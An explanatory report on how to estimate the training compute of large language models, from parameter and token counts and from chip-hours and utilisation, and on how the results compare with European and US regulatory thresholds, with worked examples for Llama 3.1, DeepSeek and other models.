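Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, keeping its parameters fixed while they train the rest. Each frozen parameter still requires two operations per token in the forward pass, and usually two more to carry gradients back to trainable parameters in earlier layers. The chip skips only the calculation of the frozen parameter's own gradient, so the total is about four operations per token instead of six. If no earlier layers need training, the chip can also skip the backward pass through the frozen part, leaving two.

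When Meta experimented with adding vision to Llama 3, it trained an image encoder and new connecting layers but froze the language model's parameters.

The difference matters to companies that modify other developers' models. Suppose a company adds 100 million trainable parameters throughout a frozen 70-billion-parameter model and trains them on 100 billion tokens. At four operations per frozen parameter per token, the modification takes about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Applying 6ND to the whole model gives 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would put the company above the European fallback threshold for modifying models without systemic risk, about 3.3 × 10^22. Counting only the new parameters gives 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which is more than 400 times too low.

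6ND also fails when a model uses the same parameter several times on one input. Many image models contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter of weights at each position in the picture. For such models, Epoch AI recommends counting connections instead of parameters, with two operations per connection in the forward pass.

One of Epoch AI's examples is a layer with 16 filters, each covering 5 × 5 pixels in five channels, which makes 2,000 weights. The layer applies them at 200 × 200 positions in a 400 × 400 image, so a forward pass takes 1.6 × 10^8 operations. Counting two operations per parameter would give only 4,000. Such calculations are easy to get wrong. Epoch AI's page gives 1.024 × 10^12 for this layer, apparently because it used the width of the image where its formula requires the width of the filter. The Commission avoided this problem for the image model among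 its examples by estimating compute from chip-hours.

Language models can reuse parameters too. A model that sends each token through the same layers four times takes about 24ND FLOP to train, so the 6ND estimate leaves out three-quarters of the compute.

### Inputs, timing and common mistakes

The basic estimate needs the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) for each stage of training. A fuller estimate also needs the number of layers, the width, the mix of context lengths, and a list of any frozen or reused parts. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers write out a formula for each stage and link it to supporting documents, so that a regulator can check the assumptions.

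Developers know most of this before training starts. Meta set a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, then used small runs of at most 10^22 FLOP to find the best model size for that budget. Extrapolating from those runs suggested training 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta ended up training 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. A Californian developer can use the same arithmetic to tell whether it intends to pass 10^26 FLOP, but it should repeat the calculation after training with the number of tokens it actually processed.

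Announcements usually give the token count for only the main pre-training run, so an estimate can easily leave out later stages. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters, pre-training on 14 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A long-context stage of 2 trillion tokens adds 1.2 × 10^24, and a final stage on 1 trillion tokens of selected data adds 0.6 × 10^24. The total is 1.02 × 10^25, so leaving out either later stage would put the estimate below the European threshold. If the model also generates text during a stage, that generation takes about 2ND FLOP because it needs only forward passes.

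Even a detailed technical report can leave it unclear whether the tokens from one training stage are included in another's total. Meta's report describes pre-training on 15.6 trillion tokens with a short context, "followed by" a stage that extended the context and used about 800 billion tokens. Read literally, the 800 billion are additional, which would add 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP before any correction for attention. Erben and colleagues appear to have counted them as part of the 15.6 trillion.

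Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. The same 50 trillion characters would therefore be 15.8 trillion tokens with the Llama 2 tokenizer and 12.7 trillion with the Llama 3 one. A developer who takes D from a dataset's published description may be off by about 20% before training starts.

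Some profilers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because chips carry out both with a single instruction. They are two operations in the 6ND formula, as they usually are in chipmakers' stated peak speeds. Counting them as one would halve the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.9 × 10^25, and any model between 1 and 2 × 10^25 would appear to fall below the European threshold.

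## Estimating from chip-hours and utilisation

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware records, by multiplying the number of operations its chips could have performed during training by the share of that capacity actually used. The European Commission's guidelines call this the hardware-based approach and give the formula C = N × L × H × U. N here is the number of chips, whereas in 6ND it is the number of parameters. The example below uses Nvidia's H100, the chip Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

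| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of chips | 4,000 H100s |
| L | Time in use, in seconds | 30 days, or 2.59 × 10^6 seconds |
| H | Peak speed of one chip | 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| U | Average utilisation over that time | 40% |
| C | Training compute | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

The peak speed follows from the chip's design. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) derives the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers by multiplying its 132 processing units by 4,096 operations per unit per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second. Chips have higher peaks for numbers with fewer bits, so H has to be the peak for the precision used in training.

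Developers often publish N × L as a single figure in chip-hours, which the estimator multiplies by 3,600 to get chip-seconds. Multiplying that by peak speed gives an upper limit on training compute, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. An H100 working in 16-bit precision would need 2.8 million hours at full speed to perform 10^25 operations, so a developer that used fewer H100-hours is certainly below the European threshold. The Frontier Model Forum accepts chip-days multiplied by peak speed as a first estimate for deciding which models need a closer calculation.

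### Changing numbers of chips and mixed hardware

The number of chips often changes during training, and utilisation changes with it. The Commission tells developers to apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips and then add the results. The Italian company Engineering Group did something similar for each training stage of its EngGPT2 model, to see where the model stood under the EU AI Act. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) used a peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s for each of the company's A100 chips.

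| Stage | A100-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Long-context training | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Varied, below 10% | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Total | 253,000 | | 5.7 × 10^22 |

They concluded that the model was far below 10^25 FLOP. 6ND gives 4.5 × 10^22 for the model's 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, about a fifth less than the chip-hour estimate. A single utilisation figure for the whole project must weight each stage by its chip-hours. The unweighted average of 21%, 14% and 8% is about 14%, which would have made the total nearly 30% too low.

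Under the Commission's method, a developer that trains on several types of chip at once averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. With 6,000 H100s and 2,000 A100s, the weighted average is 820 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Thirty days at 40% utilisation gives 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the midpoint of the two peaks instead would give 5.4 × 10^24, about a fifth too low. The weighted average is exact only if both types reach the same utilisation. When they don't, calculating the compute for each type separately and adding the results is safer.

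### Measuring utilisation

No chip runs at its peak speed throughout a training run. The usual measure of how close it comes is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which developers calculate from the speed of training:

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

*Mecellem Models* (2026) describes a training phase in which 400 H100s trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Turkish legal model on 7.35 million tokens per second. At six operations per parameter per token, training used 7.5 × 10^16 operations per second. The chips' combined peak was 3.96 × 10^17, so model FLOP utilisation (MFU) was about 19%. The paper reports slightly higher medians for this model, 20.3% to 20.7%, probably because its calculation includes attention or uses a more exact parameter count.

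Developers count operations per token in different ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, uses six operations per active parameter and leaves out attention. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes attention to the whole context. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a context length of 8,192 tokens, this adds 29% to the count. Two developers training that model at the same speed on the same chips could therefore report MFUs of 31% and 40%.

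The hardware-based estimate is less independent than it looks, because MFU is calculated from a formula for the model's operations per token. Multiplying MFU by the number of chips, their peak speed and the training time cancels the hardware terms and leaves the number of tokens times the operations per token. If the developer assumed six operations per parameter for each token, the result is 6ND. Any error in the operations per token causes the same proportional error in the total.

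Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia found such mistakes in practice. For one job on 288 chips, the training software reported an MFU of 54% because it calculated it as if parts of the model were four times as wide as they were. The corrected figure was 18%, so a compute estimate based on the original would have been three times the correct value. Of the 608 training jobs they examined, 82 had this mistake or a similar one.

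The proposed alternative is to measure utilisation on the chip itself. This method multiplies the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits are active by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. It requires no knowledge of the model. In controlled tests, the result was typically one or two percentage points above the true figure, mainly because chips pad matrices with zeros to fit fixed block sizes. At a utilisation of 25%, an error of that size raises the compute estimate by 4% to 8%.

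### What utilisation to expect

Erben and colleagues put the usual MFU for language models at 20% to 60%. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Large runs lose more time because thousands of chips have to exchange results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that this communication takes about 10% to 15% of the time on 64 chips. Developers may also split a model's layers among groups of chips, and the later groups are then idle at the start of each batch. The guide puts this loss at 15% to 25% with four groups.

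Scale doesn't always reduce utilisation, however. In *Neurograf v1* (2026), which covers five Romanian models trained on the same four H100s, the smallest model had the lowest MFU. Its training steps involved so little arithmetic that fixed overheads, such as starting calculations and synchronising chips, took up most of the time. Good software can also keep utilisation steady on very large clusters, as *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) reports for a training system tested on up to 12,288 chips.

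| Source | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 608 jobs in 2025 | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% on average |
| *Mecellem Models* | H100s, 400 in one phase | 19–21% (medians) |
| Ciarfaglia and colleagues, pre-training | Up to 512 A100s | 21% |
| *Neurograf v1* | 4 H100s | 12–51%, depending on model size |
| *BaGuaLu-2* | 128 to 12,288 | 33% on average |
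| *Beam Model Technical Report*, pre-training | 6,144 GB300s | 18% on average |

Several of the recent figures are near or below the bottom of the 20% to 60% range. They come mostly from smaller developers and research groups, so they may be weak evidence about utilisation at the largest laboratories. Few developers publish utilisation. When Epoch AI studied the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, and utilisation among them rose by about 10% a year.

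An estimator without a measured utilisation should therefore be careful about assuming a high one. The Commission assumed 50% in both of its hardware-based examples. In one, an image model took 200,000 A100-hours to train, which the Commission calculates as about 10^23 FLOP, the threshold for general-purpose models. The unrounded result is 1.08 × 10^23, so the model would be under the threshold at any utilisation below 46%.

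Utilisation can also vary widely between stages. Reflection's median utilisation was 13.7% when it trained Beam on contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% on contexts of 512,000. Utilisation is also low when a model generates text, as it does during reinforcement learning.

### Recomputation and the difference between MFU and HFU

During the forward pass, a chip normally stores each layer's activations for use in the backward pass. These take up a lot of memory, so developers can discard some or all of them and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches that layer. This is called recomputation, or activation checkpointing. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, and the total from 6ND to 8ND.

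MFU leaves out these repeated operations, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes them. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) explains that the operations counted in MFU depend only on the model, while HFU counts those the hardware performs. The paper's method avoids most recomputation, so the two figures were close for a model with a trillion parameters, at 56.3% MFU and 57.0% HFU. With full recomputation, HFU is a third higher than MFU, so a run with an MFU of 30% has an HFU of 40%.

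The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude recomputation from training compute. A developer that enters HFU into the formula will therefore overstate its countable compute by up to a third. A model whose countable compute is between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP could appear to exceed the European threshold when it doesn't.

It isn't always obvious whether a developer's utilisation figure includes recomputation. Pedersen and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter image and video model for which the training software reported a utilisation of 26%, while the chips' own counters gave 34%. The software had left out recomputation, and including it raised the reported figure to 33%. They treat the omission as an error and corrected it, but 26% was the right figure for an estimate under the Commission's rule.

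The Forum argues that recomputation only replaces information the chip could have kept in memory, and does not make the model more capable. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) disagree in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Their counting rule includes even operations that were not needed in theory, such as multiplications by zero. They list excluding recomputation among several practices that would let developers "game the system" by leaving large parts of their work out of the count.

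Suppose two developers train identical models that each need 8 × 10^24 FLOP without recomputation. One has enough memory to avoid recomputation, but the other has less and recomputes all activations, so its chips perform 1.07 × 10^25 operations. If recomputation counted, only the second developer would exceed the European threshold, although its model is no more capable. That is a good reason to exclude recomputation from a threshold meant to identify capable models.

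Recomputation is also a poor way to hide compute, since the extra operations slow training down without improving the model. The objection applies more strongly to mislabelling. A developer could describe other forward passes as recomputation, such as those that generate or score training data, and an outsider looking at chip activity would see little difference. Ordinary full recomputation accounts for two of every eight operations, which limits how much a developer can plausibly mislabel. A developer that excludes more than a quarter of the operations its chips performed in training should have to explain what else it left out.

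Excluding recomputation makes no difference to some runs. Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on sequences of 8,000 tokens without recomputation, and Reflection did not need it for Beam's pre-training. Reflection did use full recomputation for reinforcement learning on long contexts, where activations take up more memory. The exclusion may therefore matter more as developers use more compute for such training. California's and New York's definitions don't mention recomputation.

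### Llama 3.1 405B from its chip-hours

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta used 16-bit precision, for which NVIDIA also gives the H100's peak as 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. For utilisation, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 38% to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the context length. It also lists the speeds behind these percentages: 430, 400 and 380 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip. Dividing by the peak gives 43.5%, 40.4% and 38.4%, which agrees with Meta's percentages apart from rounding. Most of the run probably used the middle configuration, with 16,384 chips and short contexts, so 40% is a reasonable average:

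30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The total moves in exact proportion to utilisation:

| Assumed utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 35% | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 38% (Meta's lowest) | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 43% (Meta's highest) | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 |

An outsider who knew the chip-hours, but knew only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, would estimate the training compute at 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is well above the European threshold and below the Californian one, but the same uncertainty about utilisation would leave it unclear whether a model close to either threshold had crossed it.

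The estimate of 4.4 × 10^25 is about 16% higher than the 3.8 × 10^25 that 6ND gives. Attention explains part of the gap, since including it raises the architecture-based estimate to about 4.1 × 10^25. Lost time could explain the rest. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of pre-training and reports only that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. If the model card counts all the hours for which the chips were reserved, and 93% of them were useful, the hardware-based estimate also comes to about 4.1 × 10^25. This agreement is only weak evidence for that figure, because it is unclear whether the card counts idle hours or includes fine-tuning.

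Readers can also easily pick the wrong number from the card. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces the card's text, which gives a cumulative 39.3 million H100-hours, a figure that covers all three sizes of Llama 3.1. Using it for the largest model alone would give 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 27% too high.

### Mistakes with utilisation, hours and peak speeds

Monitoring dashboards often display a percentage labelled "GPU utilisation", which usually means the share of time in which the chip was doing anything. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that this number can stay high while MFU falls, because a chip waiting for data from memory still counts as busy. For Llama 3.1 405B, putting a hypothetical dashboard reading of 95% into the formula would give 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. The Commission's guidelines make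 this mistake easy, because they define U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" and never mention MFU or explain how to measure it.

A developer overestimates compute if it multiplies idle and failed hours by a utilisation figure measured only while training was running smoothly. Reflection published enough detail about Beam to show the size of the error. Pre-training occupied 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days, and the report uses a peak of 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip. MFU was 21% at steady speed but averaged 18% over all steps, because training ran slowly for a while after each of 103 restarts. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. Failures and restarts took up most of the remaining time, and Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days.

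| Calculation for Beam's pre-training | FLOP |
|---|---|
| All 21.9 days at 21% | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| All 21.9 days at 18% | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 77% of the time at 18% | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 6ND, with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The least careful estimate from chip-hours is 64% higher than the 6ND estimate, while the most careful is within 9% of it. A developer can either count only productive hours or count all hours and average utilisation over them, including idle ones, but must not mix the two methods.

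Published chip-hours may not follow either convention consistently. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists H200-hours for each stage of a released model, leaving out tests, retries and discarded runs. For the long-context stage, however, it counts all the time the cluster was allocated, including start-up and recovery. Applying one utilisation figure to the total would overstate that stage's compute relative to the others.

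A chip's advertised peak speed can be twice the peak available in ordinary training. Chipmakers sometimes advertise the speed with sparsity, when half of the weights in each small block are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training doesn't use this sparsity. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* shows the correction for the GB200, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72 chips. The advertised 16-bit speed of a rack is 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s with sparsity. Dividing by 72 and then by two gives a usable peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

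If a developer uses the sparse peak to calculate both the MFU and the total, the error cancels out. The sparse peak doubles the total only if the MFU was calculated from the ordinary peak. An estimator who uses a published MFU should therefore check which peak it is based on. Beam's 18%, for instance, is based on 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so combining it with the GB200's 2,500 × 10^12 FLOP/s would overstate the total by 11%.

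Shared hardware is harder to correct for. Reflection's racks each hold 72 chips, but the main training job used only 64 in each. The rest served as spares and ran less important work in the meantime, so counting installed chips would have overstated N by an eighth. The problem is worse when several programs run on the same chip, because the usual monitoring tools can't separate one program's utilisation from another's. If those programs use different precisions, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest number format. This is likely to overstate the total, which they consider the safer error.

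### Why the JRC authors prefer this method for regulation

In their JRC study, Erben and colleagues recommend hardware-based measurement as the main method for regulators. It needs only four inputs, which a developer can supply without revealing the model's design or dataset size. They also value the method because it doesn't depend on the training technique. For example, the chip-hours would include the compute AlphaGo Zero used to search for good moves.

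That last advantage is limited because the same study defines utilisation as MFU. If the developer calculates MFU with six operations per parameter for each training token, the search adds hours but lowers MFU, so the estimated total stays the same. The method captures unfamiliar techniques only when the utilisation figure comes from the chips' counters, or when the developer has already worked out how many operations the technique needs. The counters would also include recomputation, which the developer would have to subtract under the Commission's rule.

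The method fails for computation on hardware that the developer doesn't control. Suppose a developer pays to use another company's model through an API and trains on the private data that model generates. The developer knows how many tokens it bought, but not which chips produced them or how busy those chips were. If the law counts that computation, the developer needs another way to estimate it. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on what the developer knows about the service and the market price of compute.

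Chip-hours also can't show what the operations were for. On the same day, a cluster may train the model, run a separate model that scores its answers and test the latest version. The Commission counts some of this work and excludes the rest. A developer could separate the two from hardware records alone only by running them on different chips, which could slow communication between the chips. Erben and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers not to exclude particular techniques from the definition, but the Commission's guidelines exclude several. A European developer will usually need the architecture-based method as well, at least for the stages in which counted and uncounted work share chips.

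Complete records would also be unwieldy. Erben and colleagues estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, a piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so the list of working chips keeps changing. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips in use, average utilisation and total running time instead of a log for each chip.

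## Adjusting for mixture-of-experts models and low-precision arithmetic

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is easy to estimate because the model uses every parameter for every token and Meta trained it in 16-bit precision. Many newer models differ on both points. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, which changes N in 6ND. Developers also increasingly train with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which changes the peak speed in the hardware-based formula. A mistake about either can put the estimate on the wrong side of a threshold.

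### How a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens

Each layer of a dense language model has an attention step followed by a large block of parameters, the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In most layers, a mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller networks called experts. A router (or gating network) scores each expert using the token's representation. The layer sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The remaining experts do no arithmetic for that token in the forward or backward pass. Different tokens go to different experts, so training on a large batch still adjusts nearly all the parameters.

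DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a well-documented example. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion for each token. Of its 61 layers, 58 contain experts. Each of those has 256 routed experts, of which the router picks eight, and one shared expert that processes every token. An expert has about 44 million parameters, so the total divides roughly as follows:

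| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Parameters | Active for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 654 billion | 20 billion |
| Shared experts | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| Attention and everything else | 14 billion | 14 billion |
| Total | 671 billion | 37 billion |

An estimator who counted the eight chosen experts in each layer but forgot the shared one would leave out about 7% of the active parameters. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, so that omission would be too large. The Forum lets developers ignore the router, which makes little difference here because DeepSeek-V3's routers have about 0.1 billion parameters in total, or 0.3% of the active parameters.

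Routing adds almost no arithmetic, but it takes up part of each chip's capacity. The chosen experts are often on other chips, so the cluster has to send each token's representation to them and return the result. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for this traffic. This lowers utilisation without adding operations to the count, so an outsider who assumes the utilisation of a dense model may overestimate the compute of a mixture-of-experts model.

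### Active or total parameters

DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The two possible values of N give very different results:

| Parameters used for N | 6ND | Compared with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 37 billion active | 3.3 × 10^24 | One third |
| 671 billion in total | 6.0 × 10^25 | Six times |

The European Commission's shortcut formula multiplies six by the "total number of model parameters" and the number of tokens, so it is easy to overestimate a mixture-of-experts model's compute by counting all its parameters. The Commission's guidelines provide that formula only for some dense models. Their general rule multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, and an expert that processes no tokens performs no operations. Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend counting only active parameters in their JRC study.

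DeepSeek's chip records also rule out the total-parameter estimate. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower connections between chips but the same speed at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. If every chip had run at its 8-bit peak for the whole time, the cluster would have performed 1.9 × 10^25 operations, a third of the total-parameter estimate.

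The active-parameter estimate is slightly low. DeepSeek pre-trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and attention adds about 14% at that length. Kaplan's formula gives only 5% with the model's width of 7,168, because DeepSeek-V3's attention heads work with about 20,500 numbers per token, nearly three times that width. An extra module that learns to predict one token further ahead adds about 4% to the operations in each pass, though DeepSeek can discard it after training. With both corrections, the total is about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates 2.9 × 10^24. All of these figures are far below 10^25, so only the choice between active and total parameters affects whether the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 exceeds that threshold.

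### Open-weight models from 2025 and 2026

That margin has since shrunk. The necessary figures are in *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers a smaller "Flash" model and a larger "Pro" model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND, active | 6ND, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
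| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

All four models are below the European threshold when their training compute is calculated from active parameters. Using total parameters instead would put all four above it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro above California's threshold too.

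DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute is 3% below 10^25 FLOP, excluding attention, the token-prediction module and all post-training. The module has the same configuration as in DeepSeek-V3, where it added about 4%. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used them to teach the final model. Even if much of that work falls outside the Commission's definition, the model's cumulative total is probably above 10^25 FLOP.

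Moonshot AI's more recent model, Kimi K3, is larger still. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Each token goes to 16 of 896 experts, plus two shared ones. At 6 × 104 billion operations per token, a model of this size passes 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more tokens than Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2. If trained on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was, it would reach 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

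An outsider can easily overestimate training compute because short descriptions often give only the total parameter count. For instance, the Hugging Face listing for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. If its share of active parameters is similar to Kimi K3's, using 2.8 trillion for N would make the estimate about 27 times too high.

Some models don't have a fixed number of active parameters. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists LongCat-2.0, which activates between 33 and 56 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, depending on the token. If such a model were trained on 30 trillion tokens, 6ND would give between 5.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. The right value of N is the average number of active parameters over all training tokens, which the developer can log but an outsider can only guess.

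### Does an active-parameter count miss capability?

Experts that are inactive for one token still make a model more capable, because they can store knowledge the model needs for other tokens. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's weaker results on knowledge tests to its smaller number of parameters, although it came close to V4-Pro on reasoning when allowed to reason for longer. A count of active parameters does not account for this stored knowledge, so a developer can add experts and gain some ability while the reported total rises only slightly, because of the larger router.

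Developers have been raising the ratio of total to active parameters, probably to save money. DeepSeek-V2, from 2024, had 11 total parameters for each active one. The ratio rose to 18 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. As a result, models below a fixed threshold may be stronger than its drafters expected. DeepSeek reported that V3, which is below the European threshold, outperformed the other open models of its time, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above that threshold.

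The AI Act sets its threshold in operations, and an idle expert performs none, which is the legal argument against counting idle experts. Total parameter count is also a poor measure of ability. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of DeepSeek-V3.2 on most benchmarks. V3.2 is a successor to V3 and the same size, while V4-Flash has less than half as many total parameters and about a third as many active ones. Better data, better design and more training tokens evidently outweighed size on either measure. Comparing V4-Flash with V4-Pro does not isolate the effect of idle experts either, because V4-Pro also took nearly four times as much compute to train.

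The reply is convincing as an account of what developers must report. The objection applies better to the level of the threshold, or to the Commission's power to designate models below it. Annex XIII of the Act, which sets the criteria for designation, lists the number of parameters separately from the amount of computation, so the Commission can consider a model's total size without inflating its operation count.

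### Structured sparsity

Sparsity also occurs at a much finer scale. In Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and the chip skips them. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on the non-zero parameters. If a 100-billion-parameter model followed the pattern throughout training on 20 trillion tokens, N would be 50 billion and the total would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 1.2 × 10^25 without sparsity.

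That shortcut may give too low a total. Zero weights save arithmetic in the forward pass and in calculating the gradients for the activations. But to calculate the gradients for the weights, the chip multiplies activations by gradients from the next layer, and neither is sparse. Unless the developer makes one of them sparse too, training takes about four operations per parameter per token, counting all 100 billion parameters. The total is then 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a third more than the shortcut gives.

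For the hardware-based method, Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed that corresponds to the sparsity. Chipmakers' advertised sparse speeds count skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them, so someone who wants to count only operations on non-zero weights should keep the ordinary peak speed.

### Why precision changes speed but not the count

A format with fewer bits can represent fewer distinct numbers. A 4-bit floating-point number has 15 possible values: zero and, with either sign, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. But numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need smaller multiplication circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak speed. The H100 and H800 have peak speeds of 989 × 10^12 operations per second in BF16 and 1,979 × 10^12 in FP8.

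FP4 can bring a larger gain. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that the GB200 runs FP4 at four times its BF16 speed, and the GB300 at six times. Both chips run FP8 at twice their BF16 speed, so moving from FP8 to FP4 triples the speed of the GB300.

The Commission's guidelines require developers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same, because it regards the number of operations as the main driver of capability. Erben and colleagues say that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

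A developer using lower precision therefore reaches a threshold sooner. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 GB200s would take about 12 days to perform 10^25 operations in BF16. If they could do all the work in FP4 at the same utilisation, they would take three days. A regulator who knew the chip-hours but wrongly assumed BF16 would then estimate a quarter of the true figure, or a sixth if the chips were GB300s.

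### DeepSeek-V3 from its chip-hours

DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept attention, the routers, the embeddings and the output layer in 16-bit or 32-bit formats. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, credits FP8 with a large reduction in computational cost. FP8 reduced the chip time but left the number of operations unchanged.

The 2.664 million H800-hours amount to 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. To match the 6ND estimate of 3.3 × 10^24, utilisation must have been about 35% of the BF16 peak or 17% of the FP8 peak. Both describe the same speed, so either gives the right total with its own peak. Pairing one format's peak with the other's utilisation does not:

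| Peak speed used | Utilisation used | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 35%, measured against BF16 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| FP8 | 17%, measured against FP8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| FP8 | 35%, measured against BF16 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| BF16 | 17%, measured against FP8 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V3 remains below the European threshold in all four cases. But the doubling error would wrongly place a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP above the threshold, and the halving error would wrongly place a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP below it. An estimator therefore needs to know which number format a published utilisation figure is based on.

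An outsider without a measured utilisation gets a wider range of estimates. With the 50% that the Commission assumed in its examples, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the BF16 peak and 9.5 × 10^24 at the FP8 peak, which is almost at the 10^25 threshold. Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed gives an upper limit only if the estimator uses the peak speed of the fastest format in the run. At the FP8 peak that limit is 1.9 × 10^25, so showing that DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold requires some evidence that utilisation was below 53% of that peak. Using the BF16 peak instead would give 9.5 × 10^24, which would seem to prove that the model is below the threshold without any such evidence.

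When a run mixes formats, its true maximum speed lies between their peaks. The estimator can calculate it by dividing each format's share of the operations by its speed, adding the results and taking the reciprocal. Suppose a GB200 does 84% of its operations in FP4, at four times the BF16 speed, and 16% in BF16:

1 ÷ (0.84 ÷ 4 + 0.16 ÷ 1) = 2.7 times the BF16 peak

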